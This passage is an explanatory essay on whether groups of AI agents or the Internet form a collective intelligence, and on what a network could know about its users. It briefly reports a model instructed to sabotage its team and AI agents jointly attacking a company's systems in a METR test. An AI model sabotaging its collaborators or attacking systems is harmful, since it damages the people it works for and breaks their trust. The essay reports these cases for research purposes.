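A group that discusses such questions and gets 78 per cent right has therefore gained nothing from the discussion, although it does better than any of its members. If it gets 85 per cent right, the discussion has added about 7 percentage points. If it gets 70 per cent right, the members would have done better to skip the discussion and leave the answers to the clerk.

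Cutting the links removes both the contact between members and the way it is organised. To separate the two, an experimenter can rearrange the links while keeping the amount of contact the same. The court is a simple example. Suppose there was a contract and a breach, and each judge has a 70 per cent chance of being right about each, again independently. A judge must be right about both to be sure of voting for the correct verdict, which happens only 49 per cent of the time. A majority vote on the verdict is then right about 48 per cent of the time. If the judges vote separately on the contract and the breach, each majority has a 0.784 chance of being right, and the verdict is right in 0.784 × 0.784, or about 61 per cent, of cases. If there was a contract but no breach, the vote on the verdict does better, by 89 per cent to 83.

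The judges and their opinions are the same under both rules, so no judge can take credit for the difference, though perhaps whoever wrote the court's rules can. Jørgensen and colleagues similarly varied the rules when they compared voting systems in their simulated countries, but they measured how much each country behaved like a single agent, not how well it solved a problem.

Slowing the links shows whether the exchange has to keep up with events. If every tin price arrived a month late, the canner would keep using tin through the shortage and might switch to glass after the mine had reopened. Hayek made the related point that the price system works less well as prices become more rigid. A month's delay would harm an encyclopaedia much less.

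These comparisons do not divide the credit into shares that add up. Suppose one person knows where a safe is, another knows the combination, and they can open it only if they talk. If we remove either person or the link between them, the safe stays shut, so each of the three could be given all the credit. No particular share of the achievement belongs to the network, but we can still say what the two people would lose without the link.

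The same approach partly solves Kelly's problem, because the searcher no longer has to filter out human intelligence. She can keep the same people, change the links between them and compare the results. But people keep what they have already learned from the network. The baker may have learned half of what he knows from other forums, and an experiment that cut him off for a week would make that knowledge look like his own. People also find other links when they lose one, so the woman with the collapsed loaf might telephone her aunt.

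This question could be tested on a single baking forum, though not responsibly on the whole Internet. The forum's owners could send some questions to the members who usually answer them, send others to members chosen at random, and delay a third set by a day. If the answers were equally good in every case, the credit would belong mostly to the bakers. If they got much worse when the routing was random, although the same bakers were still online, the forum had been contributing something of its own. The owners would need different questions for each condition because people, unlike fresh copies of a program, remember what they have already been asked.

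## Do groups of AI agents form a single intelligence?

Groups of AI agents are the easiest collectives to test, because an experimenter can restart them for every trial and read every message they send. Researchers have now tested groups of three agents and a population of two million. But Meertens and colleagues note that there is little guidance on when to assess the members of such a group and when to assess the group as a whole.

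### General intelligence in pieces

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes the patchwork hypothesis, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of narrower agents that have complementary skills and pass work to one another. AGI here means a system able to do any task that people routinely do. Most work on AI safety assumes instead that it will arrive as a single program from a single developer.

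Their example is a financial report that none of the agents could have produced alone. One agent takes the request and splits it into tasks. Another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures, and a fourth runs code to find trends. The first agent then writes the summary.

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect such networks to grow for economic reasons. The most capable model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will use cheaper, specialised models, and shared protocols already let agents find and instruct one another. People might also belong to the network. If they did only narrow jobs while the agents set the goals, the researchers would still count the network as a patchwork intelligence in a weaker sense.

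A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but nobody releases a network. Its skills might accumulate slowly, or a better program for handing out tasks might suddenly combine existing skills. Tomašev and colleagues therefore think that people may not recognise a patchwork intelligence at once. They suggest looking for tasks that the network routinely solves but no member can solve alone, across enough subjects to count as general. They would also track how difficult these tasks become and how quickly new collaborations add to them, and look for stable, busy clusters in the pattern of exchanges, which might act as lasting "intelligence cores".

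The paper forecasts such a network but does not claim that one exists. The forecast depends on single models remaining uneven in their abilities. They have improved a good deal since 2025, so one might become general before any network does.

Engineers can already build a group of agents that does what no member can do alone. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completes a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, that takes more than a million steps. Each agent handles one small step, and agents vote on the answer. On its own, a program that makes a mistake on one step in a hundred has a 37 per cent chance of getting through a hundred steps without error and practically no chance of getting through a million. If nine such programs vote on every step and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about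 once in 80 million steps, and the chance of a perfect million-step run is about 99 per cent.

But people designed this division of labour and supplied the goal. One program that answered every step nine times could do equally well if its mistakes were independent. So whether the group can do something that "no member can" depends on how many attempts we allow each member.

Agents that have to organise themselves have done worse. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026), teams of four language models discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted. In one exercise, the models ranked fifteen items by how useful they would be after a fire on a yacht. One model had the reasoning behind the US Coast Guard's ranking, and in some trials the researchers told the team which model that was. Human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is, but the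 teams of models did substantially worse than the expert working alone.

On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, teams of stronger models scored between 6.3 and 41.1 per cent below their best member. (A team that got 60 questions right when its best member got 80 would be 25 per cent below.) The transcripts showed the models compromising between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. Because of this compromising, a member told to sabotage the team did little damage.

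These results count against discussion as a route to patchwork intelligence, but less against delegation. The agents that write the financial report don't need to agree about anything, but someone still has to send each job to the right agent and use the result. Pappu and colleagues found that their teams had more trouble using the result than choosing the agent.

### Information that no part carries

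A group of agents may outperform any one member only because it has more agents. Christoph Riedl, a researcher at Northeastern University, developed a test to distinguish a collection of agents from an integrated whole in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025). The test is based on synergy, which is information about an outcome that several parts carry together but none carries alone. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, use eyesight as an example. Information about colour is redundant because we still see colour with one eye closed, but some information about depth is synergistic because it comes only from combining the two views.

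A staircase light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom is a simpler case. Flipping either switch changes the light, which is on when the switches are in different positions and off when they are in the same position. Logicians call this rule "exclusive or". Suppose each switch is equally likely to be up or down. If we know only that the bottom switch is up, the light is still equally likely to be on or off, so we have learned nothing about it. The same is true of the top switch. If we know both positions, we know whether the light is on, which is one bit of information. In symbols,

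I(X₁; Y) = 0

I(X₂; Y) = 0

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1

where X₁ and X₂ are the switches, Y is the light, and I is the number of bits that one thing gives us about another. The whole bit is synergistic.

Riedl's main formula applies this idea to a group that changes over time:

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

V_t is the state of the whole group in round t, and X_{k,t} is what member k does in that round. The first term measures how well the group's present state predicts its next state. The sum adds up how well each member's present behaviour predicts the group's next state. If S is positive, the group's present state carries information about its future that the members, taken one at a time, do not account for. The theory behind the formula comes from *Reconciling emergences* (2020), which found that a system's capacity for emergent features depends on the amount of synergy between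 its parts.

S can also be negative in a group that has synergy. Suppose all ten members of a group aim high in one round and low in the next. The group's state predicts its next state perfectly, which gives one bit of information, but so does each member's behaviour. The formula therefore subtracts the same bit ten times, giving S = 1 − 10 = −9. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, warn that redundancy can hide synergy in this way. They add that members who behave exactly alike can produce only redundancy, so a group of clones needs some source of difference to have synergy.

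Synergy, like agency, also depends on how the observer divides the network into parts. We could describe the staircase by the position of the bottom switch and by whether the two switches match. We could then work out whether the light is on from the second fact alone, so the synergy disappears even though the wiring is unchanged. Mediano and colleagues accept this, because a measure of how a whole relates to its parts should change when the parts do. According to Riedl and Rosas, a full accounting of which parts carry which information becomes intractable with six or more parts, so researchers examine pairs or trios, or use a summary measure such as S.

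### Ten agents and a hidden number

Riedl tested groups of ten agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In each round, every agent named a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and did not know the group's size. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

A single player who chose the total directly would need at most nine guesses to find the target, halving the remaining range each time. Ten players who all think alike can get stuck. Suppose the target is 64. If everyone guesses 6, the total is 60, which is too low. If everyone then guesses 7, the total is 70, which is too high, and the group can alternate between the two forever. They would reach 64 if four players said 7 and six said 6, but they have no way to agree on who says which.

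Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents got only the rules and the advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the second, they also got personas, such as a Serbian engineer in Berlin who works on quantum computers and likes classical music. In the third, they got personas and an instruction to think about what the others might guess and adjust to complement them. Riedl did not test the instruction without personas, so we do not know whether it would have worked by itself.

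The formula defined the group's state as the difference between the total and the target, and an agent's state as the difference between its guess and an equal share of the target. Chance patterns in short games can look like synergy, so Riedl compared each game with shuffled versions of itself. One shuffle swaps the guesses among the agents within each round. The total stays the same, but no agent keeps a habit of guessing low, so any synergy that came from lasting roles is lost. The other shuffle disrupts the timing, which breaks up the agents' adjustments to one another from round to round. A game passes at the 5 per cent level if it scores higher than about 95 per cent of its shuffled versions.

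The table shows some of the results. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if there were no real effect.

| | Rules only | Personas | Personas and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that passed a test for synergy between pairs of agents | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Evidence that S is above zero | p = 1.5 × 10^−16 | p = 6.6 × 10^−7 | p = 0.02 |
| Evidence that trios of agents predict the next total | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10^−14 |

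Coordination became stable only in the groups with the instruction. In those groups alone, the guesses of three agents helped to predict whether the next total would be relatively high or low. But these groups also had the weakest evidence of synergy on these measures. Their trios predicted no more than the best pair within each trio, and Riedl concludes that the stability came from agents aligning with one another, which is a form of redundancy. A search for synergy alone could therefore favour groups whose coordination never became stable.

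Stable coordination did not clearly help the agents win either, since success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Riedl found that success was more likely when a group had both synergy and redundancy, but neither predicted success alone. This fits the game, because the agents need to aim at the same target without all making the same move. He also estimated that the instruction raised success indirectly by increasing synergy, but this effect fell just short of statistical significance.

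### How 3.5 per cent can be highly significant

When Riedl tested S in each of the 600 games separately, only about 21 (3.5 per cent) passed at the 5 per cent level. If there were no synergy, about 30 would pass by chance. Yet when he pooled all the games, the p-value was below 10^−16.

Both results can be right. He pooled the games with Fisher's method, which adds up

−2 · ln(p)

for every game, where p is that game's own p-value. With 600 games and no effect, the sum should be about 1,200, give or take 49. Now suppose that every game had a p-value of 0.2. None of them would pass at the 5 per cent level, but each would add 3.2, and the sum would be about 1,930, which is almost impossible by luck. In the same way, an inspector who tosses 600 coins ten times each might prove that the mint makes them slightly lopsided without being able to point to a single bad coin.

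The rest of the games therefore matter more than the few that passed the test. Riedl also tried Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model whose groups mostly failed at the game. Nearly the same share of its games, 3.3 per cent, passed the test, but the pooled p-value was 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest success rates of the four other models he tried. Its pooled result was not significant either (p = 0.66), though a second analysis found synergy in two of the three conditions.

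A pooled result can show that the real games differ from the shuffled ones, but not why. If shuffling removes something trivial, such as a gradual drift in the guesses, every game will differ slightly in the same direction, and pooling 600 small differences will produce a tiny p-value. Riedl therefore removed steady trends and repeated the analysis. The typical score was still 0.07 bits above that of the shuffled games, though more than a quarter of the games scored below it.

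Some of the synergy may also come from the referee's feedback. The feedback depends on the total, and all ten agents react to it, much as buyers react to the price of tin. The present total therefore helps to predict the next one even if no agent considers the others. A single guess reveals little about the total, so S could be positive for this reason alone. To correct for this, Riedl subtracted the behaviour of simple programs that only halve the range, and some synergy remained. But those programs all make the same guess, so they are a poor model of ten varied agents who ignore one another.

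This matters for larger networks, because we cannot run the Internet 600 times. A test that works only when hundreds of games are pooled could show that a certain kind of network tends to have synergy, but not whether a particular network does.

Riedl warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness, since it also occurs in very simple systems. The two staircase switches have as much synergy about the light as two switches can, but they have no goals. Synergy is also measured by observing what a group does, whereas the causal account of collective agency requires predictions about how the group responds to interventions. Synergy may be a useful clue that a group is worth testing in that way.

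### Two million agents on one website

In late January 2026, a discussion site called Moltbook opened to AI agents only. Within three days, more than 150,000 had registered. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Screenshots spread worldwide, and some people took them as signs of a new kind of machine intelligence.

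People probably produced much of this. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found only about 17,000 human account holders behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a flaw let people post as any agent. Another investigator found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed.

Li tried to separate human prompting from independent activity using the timing of accounts' posts. The agents' software wakes them on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, while a person can tell an agent to post at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. This score is 0 if every gap is four hours, and above 1 if the gaps are one hour, one hour and ten hours.

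Li counts an account as autonomous if it scores below 0.5 and as human-influenced if it scores above 1. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. None of the six themes that made headlines began with a clearly autonomous account. The posts about consciousness and Crustafarianism started with irregular accounts. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came from the site's instructions.

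These percentages are rough. An agent that wakes every four hours and posts half the time, at random, scores about 0.7 without any human involvement, so Li's method would classify it as unclear. Li also had no accounts known to be autonomous to check the method against. The best evidence for the method comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 per cent of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall, as one would expect if the keenest owners hurried back. But Li attributes a rise in regular accounts over the following days to scheduled agents returning before their owners, and the two explanations don't fit together well.

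Even autonomous agents on Moltbook were following people's instructions. Each agent's owner had given it a file describing its personality, and the site suggested topics. An agent could run by itself for a month and still be following a description that somebody wrote on the first day.

The site also shows how the search for busy clusters could go wrong. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of the comments that Li collected in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on one day. When two of them commented on the same post, they typically did so about 12 seconds apart. The accounts were probably a bot farm, in which somebody runs many accounts with a script, but on a map of the exchanges they would look like a closely coordinated core.

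### Questions that nobody answered

By April 2026, Moltbook had more than two million agents. For *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) posted tasks there from ordinary-looking accounts to see how the population would respond.

The hardest tasks were 2,158 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Two of the models that commonly powered Moltbook's agents got 7.0 and 15.7 per cent right when they worked alone. On Moltbook, 98.4 per cent of the questions received no comment, and only 0.19 per cent received a correct one. Of the 35 questions that did attract comments, four received at least one correct comment. The single models got five and seven of the same 35 right, which is too small a difference to mean much.

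The researchers then tried school arithmetic, with the facts spread over several comments. One post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years. Other accounts commented that she plays 40 games a year and scores 21 points a game, so the answer is 4 × 40 × 21, or 3,360. The site's own agents did not respond to 93 of the 103 problems. They made twelve attempts at the other ten, and eleven were correct. In the simplest task, an agent had only to read the last number in a thread and reply with the next one. Thirty-five of the 50 threads got no reply. The other 15 got 17 replies, of which only six continued the count correctly.

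Li and colleagues conclude that scale alone does not produce collective intelligence. They show that it did not do so on the site they studied, but the agents' failure to respond to exam questions is weak evidence about what they could do together. Most people would also ignore a stranger who posted exam questions on a social site, and the researchers did not run the same tasks on a human forum. Their stronger evidence is that replies across the whole site rarely led to further replies. If the site's two million agents do not read one another's work, they are still separate agents.

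Agents with a common task may interact much more. According to the AI evaluation organisation METR, hundreds of AI agents jointly attacked a company's systems during a test in July 2026, which raises the question of whether they acted as one agent or many.

### Imitation or interaction?

Some studies of Moltbook did find order in the agents' collective behavior. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) examined about 185,000 active agents and found many of the statistical patterns seen in human online communities, for example in how activity and popularity are distributed. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. The agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, adopted the norms of the community they were posting in and objected when others broke them. They also drifted away from the personas their owners had given them, which is some evidence that the site was changing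 them.

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including forums. An agent that posts in a philosophy community may write like the other members because it has read their posts, or because it learned during training how people write in such places. In the second case, the agents would resemble one another even if they had never been in contact.

An experimenter could test whether a group's norms come from interaction among its agents by running two copies of the same population. In one copy, agents would read one another's latest posts. In the other, they would see the same community name and rules, but posts from a different run of the experiment, so that nothing they wrote could affect what they read. Norms that appeared in both copies would have come from the models themselves or from the posts they were shown. Norms that only the connected agents developed would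 have come from their interaction. Such norms would not be enough to show intelligence, because a fashion can spread through a crowd in the same way without helping it reach any goal. The experimenter would also have to give both copies a problem and see whether the connected one solved it better.

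## What would the network know about its users?

Sejnowski wrote that Google's results for a few keywords often surprised him, and that he suspected Google knew who he was. In the week before, he had used the Internet to look for reviewers for a scientific journal, plan a trek in Patagonia and buy a BMW in a distant city. Each task presumably left a record, but on a different company's machines.

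"The Internet knows about the car" could then mean three things. The seller's archive may contain the invoice, as a library contains its books. Some part of the network, such as a program that reminds him to book a service, may use the invoice. Or the network as a whole may do something because he owns that car, and only in this case would the network itself know anything about him.

### One server has the purchase, another has its meaning

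Suppose Marta buys a drug from an online pharmacy. The pharmacy's server records the sale but not what the drug is for. A hospital's server records that the drug treats epilepsy and not migraine, but it has never received Marta's name. Between them, the two servers have to deal with four possible situations:

| | Pharmacy's server | Hospital's server | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| She bought it, and it treats epilepsy | possible | possible | possible |
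| She bought it, and it treats migraine | possible | ruled out | ruled out |
| She didn't buy it, and it treats epilepsy | ruled out | possible | ruled out |
| She didn't buy it, and it treats migraine | ruled out | ruled out | ruled out |

Suppose Marta has epilepsy only in the first situation. Neither server's records alone show that she has it, because each set also fits a situation in which she doesn't. But only the first situation fits both sets, so together they show that she has epilepsy.

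Logicians call this *distributed knowledge*. A group has distributed knowledge of a claim if the claim is true in every situation that no member's information rules out. In symbols,

D_G φ is true in s if and only if φ is true in every t such that s ∼_G t

Here s is the actual situation, G is the group, φ is the claim, and s ∼_G t means that no member of the group can tell t apart from s. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses applied this idea to computer networks and described communication as a way to change what the system knows.

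The servers can have distributed knowledge without communicating. Galimullin and Kuijer (2025), in *Varieties of Distributed Knowledge*, call it "a kind of hypothetical knowledge", because a group has it if its members could reach the conclusion by combining what they know. Until the servers do this, an online shop may offer Marta a strobe light for her party, and nothing in the network will warn her about it.

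Someone who combines the records can use them immediately. In the 1990s Massachusetts released the hospital records of state employees without their names, but with their dates of birth, sex and postcodes. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for Cambridge for twenty dollars and looked for the governor, William Weld. Six voters shared his date of birth, three of them were men, and only one lived in his postcode. The two files already contained enough information to identify his medical record, but nobody had compared them.

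Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, suggest thinking of distributed knowledge as what an outsider would know with access to everything each member knows. On a computer network, the outsider could be a thief who has copied the databases of both the pharmacy and the hospital. The paper shows that distributed knowledge is not always what the members would know after talking to one another. For example, the pharmacy and the hospital have distributed knowledge of the claim "Marta has epilepsy and the pharmacy's server doesn't know it". If they shared their records, the pharmacy's server would know, and the claim would become false.

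A separate operator, R_G, describes what is true once the members of a group have shared everything they know. Each member can then rule out every possibility that any member could rule out before. If everyone takes part, all the distributed knowledge becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. But Halpern and Moses prove that practical computer systems cannot attain common knowledge in the strict sense, so complete sharing is an idealisation.

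Who learns the conclusion also matters. Galimullin and Kuijer distinguish definitions that require every member to learn it from definitions that require only one member to. If an advertising company buys both records, that part of the network can act on Marta's illness, but the pharmacy and the hospital know no more than before.

Even a missing message can add to what a group knows. In an example from *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2015), Alice and Betty each have a daughter who is either at the playground or at the library. A girl who is at the playground without the other must phone her own mother. If neither phone rings, Alice knows that her daughter is not at the playground alone, and Betty knows the same about hers. By combining what they know, they could work out that the girls are in the same place.

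The network as a whole would know about a person's illness only if something it does as a whole depended on that illness. To test this, an experimenter could add an invented patient's purchases to a pharmacy's records and see what changes elsewhere. If only one company's adverts change, only that company knows. For the network to know, the response would have to involve many companies' machines and serve a goal of the network's own. Nobody has shown that the Internet has such a goal, so for now "the Internet knows" can only mean that some part of it does.

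### Must a good regulator have a model?

If the network did have a goal, such as level traffic, it might need to know certain things about its users to reach it. Conant and Ashby (1970) gave a famous answer in the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They thought it followed that a brain that is good at keeping its owner alive must learn by forming models of its surroundings.

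In their theorem, a regulator responds to events in a system, and the event and the response together determine an outcome. For a network, the event might be the number of people online, the response might be to delay some software updates, and the outcome might be the load on a cable. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcome as small as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is:

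H(Z) = −Σ p(z) · log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. If the load is normal on three evenings out of four and too high on the fourth, the entropy is 0.81 bits. If it is normal on nine evenings out of ten, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and if it never varies, the entropy is zero.

Now suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes delays updates on busy evenings, which keeps the load normal, and sometimes does nothing, which makes it too high. It could make the outcome more predictable by more often choosing the response that leads to the commoner result. So it was not optimal after all. Whatever responses an optimal regulator uses for a given event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and we can keep one of them and drop the rest without losing anything. This leaves a rule,

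R = h(S)

that gives one response, R, for each event, S. Conant and Ashby call this rule a model of the system.

The theorem is correct, but it proves much less than the title suggests. It covers only the simplest of the optimal regulators. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that others may do just as well without being models, though they call them "unnecessarily complex". Success also means only that the outcome never varies, so a network that was overloaded every evening would count as perfectly regulated.

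More seriously, the rule may contain no information about the system. If a cable has plenty of spare capacity, the best policy may be to do nothing every evening. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that this constant rule would still count as a model. Even a rule that varies specifies only what to do on a busy evening, not what would happen if the network did something else.

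Thobani (2024) similarly argues, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, that this definition of a model is so permissive that it includes systems that don't use a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) adds that the theorem relies on premises that are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* says the original paper's title and summary may be the most misleading its author has seen on a mathematics paper.

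Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, kept a version of the slogan by changing what it means to have a model. In their version, an observer first decides which states of the regulator and its surroundings are good, such as those with the room between 19 and 25 degrees. If the regulator and its surroundings can stay in good states indefinitely from at least one starting point, the observer can interpret the regulator as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as signals arrive. For example, if a thermostat's heater is on only when the room is below 21 degrees, we can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is below 21 degrees.

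Virgo and colleagues stress that such a model depends on the observer's choices, in the spirit of Dennett's intentional stance, and may be trivial. A regulator that never has to respond to anything needs only the belief that anything might be the case. So a network that kept its traffic steady would have beliefs about its users in this minimal sense, but they might only be about whether many people are online.

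### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that any agent that can reach many different goals must contain a *world model*, which they define as an approximation of how likely each action is to move the agent's surroundings from one state to another.

They assume that the surroundings have a finite number of states and that the agent always sees which state they are in. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, the probabilities must never change, and the agent must have at least two actions. A goal can have several steps, such as getting a customer to open a message, then visit a shop, then buy something. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n.

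The agent need not be perfect, but its failure rate, δ, limits how far it can fall short of the best possible agent. If the best agent would reach a goal with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, this agent must reach it with probability at least 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. If that holds for all goals up to depth n, we can work out an estimate, P̂, of each true probability, P, from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

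|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate comes from asking the agent to choose between two goals. Suppose a shop's program sends discounts to a customer who uses 30 per cent of them. We ask the program to make her use either at most 20 of the next hundred discounts or more than 20. Its first action must signal which goal it has chosen. A good agent will choose "more than 20". If we change the number to 40, it will choose "at most 40". It switches at about 30, so we can infer the probability from its choices even if 0.3 appears nowhere in its program.

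With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of depth 101 must be right to within about 7 percentage points, and one that can handle depth 10,001 to within about 0.7 points. But for an event with a probability of one in a thousand, the error at depth 101 can be nearly five in a thousand, so the agent could behave as if the event never happened. The shop's program, for example, could do well for years without learning what the customer would do after a death in her family.

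Richens and colleagues also extracted models from agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Even so, the average error of the extracted models fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent optimises only the immediate result of its next action, its choices need not reveal anything useful about the probabilities of different outcomes. A program that tries only to get the next click needs to identify which of two adverts is more likely to get it, but doesn't need to estimate how likely either one is. A good deal of what the Internet seems to know about people could come from programs like this.

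The theorem's assumption of a limited failure rate is also strong. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, consider agents that are less than optimal and always act the same way in the same state with the same goal. They prove that, whatever failure rate below 100 per cent we allow, such an agent will exceed it on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore check an agent's model one piece at a time. Suppose our shop's program has a failure rate of 1 per cent on the goals that test the customer's use of discounts, up to a depth of 100. By their formula, this piece of its model must be right to within about 0.7 percentage points, compared with 6.5 under the earlier theorem. (Their check needs the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent knows something about people but can't discover it for us.)

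Lu and colleagues note that success on the web often depends on a few steps, such as logging in, choosing the right version of a product or submitting an order. An agent could predict those steps almost perfectly and still be completely wrong about everything else its users do, if its tasks don't depend on knowing those things.

None of this applies directly to a network whose only goal is to keep traffic level, because nobody can give the Internet a different goal and see what it chooses. An earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt is more relevant. As Richens and colleagues describe it, an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its surroundings must have learned a model of what causes what. A network that kept its traffic level despite bans, holidays and broken cables would be adapting in roughly this way. Many of those changes affect traffic through what people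 do, so the network would need to have learned how people respond, though perhaps only how their total traffic responds.

### Accounts and people

The assumption that the agent sees everything also fails for people, because a network receives what they type but not their reasons for typing it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that choose partly at random. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, as long as its goals are about the real states, so the agent can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has.

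But Cifuentes adds that an agent need not know the underlying world if its goals are about what it observes. I think this is the main obstacle to concluding that a network would know its users as people. Helping Marta avoid a seizure is a goal about Marta, but getting another click from an account is a goal about a signal, and an agent could become extremely good at it while representing only accounts.

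Accounts do not correspond one-to-one with people. Suppose a family shares a tablet. A program that predicts what they will watch might model the family as one customer who likes cartoons in the afternoon and murder mysteries at night. Its predictions would be good even though no such customer exists. The mother's phone, work laptop and supermarket card could also appear to belong to three different people.

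An agent with more ambitious goals would have some reason to combine the three customers into one woman. If she breaks her arm, she types more slowly on both her phone and her laptop, and she starts having her groceries delivered. A model that represents her as one woman, rather than three separate customers, can use any of these changes to predict the others instead of treating them as coincidences. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) argues more generally that models may represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions. Whether a network represents people therefore depends on whether doing so helps it achieve its goals.

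We could test whether the network models people or only their phones by having two people swap phones for a week. The model is about phones if its predictions stay with them. If the predictions soon follow the people, it represents something that belongs to each person, though perhaps only a typing rhythm. Some banks already check typing rhythm to catch thieves who have the right password.

### How much a trace gives away

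In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 volunteers to measure how well a program could infer private traits. Given one gay man and one straight man, their program could tell which was which 88 per cent of the time.

This is less accurate than it sounds when most people don't have the trait. Suppose that 50 men in 1,000 are gay. A score of 88 per cent implies roughly that the program would flag 80 per cent of them, but also 20 per cent of the straight men. It would then flag 40 gay men and 190 straight men, and be wrong about 83 per cent of the men it flagged. Somebody who acted on the list would mostly harm straight men, but would also harm the gay men it had correctly identified.

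In 2015 Wu Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell compared how well a program and people's friends could judge their personalities. About 86,000 volunteers had filled in a questionnaire, and the program predicted their scores from their Facebook Likes. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, against 0.49 for a friend's judgement. It needed ten Likes to do better than a colleague, and about 300 to do better than a husband or wife.

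If the scores follow a bell curve, we can convert a correlation, r, into the chance of correctly saying which of two random people has more of a trait:

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

By this calculation, the program judged 69 per cent of pairs correctly and a friend 66 per cent, where random guessing would get 50 per cent. The program beat the friends by about three pairs in a hundred, but it was still wrong about nearly a third of the pairs.

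Language models later made such inferences possible without training on Likes or questionnaires. In 2024 Heinrich Peters and Sandra Matz had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimate people's personalities from their Facebook posts. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.29 with the people's personality scores, which is equivalent to ranking about 59 per cent of pairs of people correctly. The models did much better with facts than with personality. When Robin Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users, it inferred attributes such as location, age and occupation with about 85 per cent accuracy. However, people had worked out the reference answers from the same users' profiles, so this figure measures agreement with careful readers more than agreement with the truth. Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and current ones probably make fewer errors.

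These results show that a part of the network can infer private things about people who never disclosed them, but not that it represents those people in any depth. The 2015 program gave each Like a weight and added up the weights, so it could rank two strangers by openness to experience without representing what either of them was open to. Language models are a harder case because they can also give reasons, which is closer to understanding.

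### Users as surroundings or as parts

In *Evidence of a Global SuperOrganism*, Kelly describes cameras, touch pads and microphones as the network's eyes, skin and ears. Most of these point at users, which suggests that users are outside the network. Yet he also writes of "billions of humans working within the One Machine", his name for the network. What the network could know about its users depends on whether we treat them as outside it or inside it.

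If users are part of the network's surroundings, it knows about them only through signals, with error rates like those above. Its world model would then also have to cover how people respond to its actions.

A group has distributed knowledge of anything that one of its members knows, and adding members never takes any away. If the users are parts of the network, it therefore has distributed knowledge of everything they know, including their secrets. Marta knows that she has epilepsy, so a network that includes her has distributed knowledge of it before she buys anything.

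This is mostly a trick of the definition, because nobody else can act on a secret that Marta keeps to herself. But if users are parts of the network, what they do is also part of what the network does. Suppose Marta tells her friends in person that she has epilepsy, and they stop sending her videos with flashing lights. The network now carries different messages because of her epilepsy, although no machine has a record of it. For that one purpose, a small group of the network's parts, her friends, knows about her epilepsy and acts on it.

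Users could also be harder for the network to notice if they are parts of it. Virgo and colleagues observe that when a system regulates its own condition, the model we can attribute to it is still a model of its surroundings. An animal that keeps its body temperature steady in this way has beliefs about the weather rather than its organs. If users are parts of the network, level traffic is a condition of the network itself, like body temperature. The network's beliefs would then be about things outside it, such as daylight, and might not concern users at all.

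A network could have a separate model of itself that includes its users. But people feel hunger without perceiving the individual cells that need sugar, and a network could likewise detect a drop in activity in Lisbon without detecting any one person there. To learn about a particular user, it would need some part that kept track of that person, as a pharmacy does with its customers.

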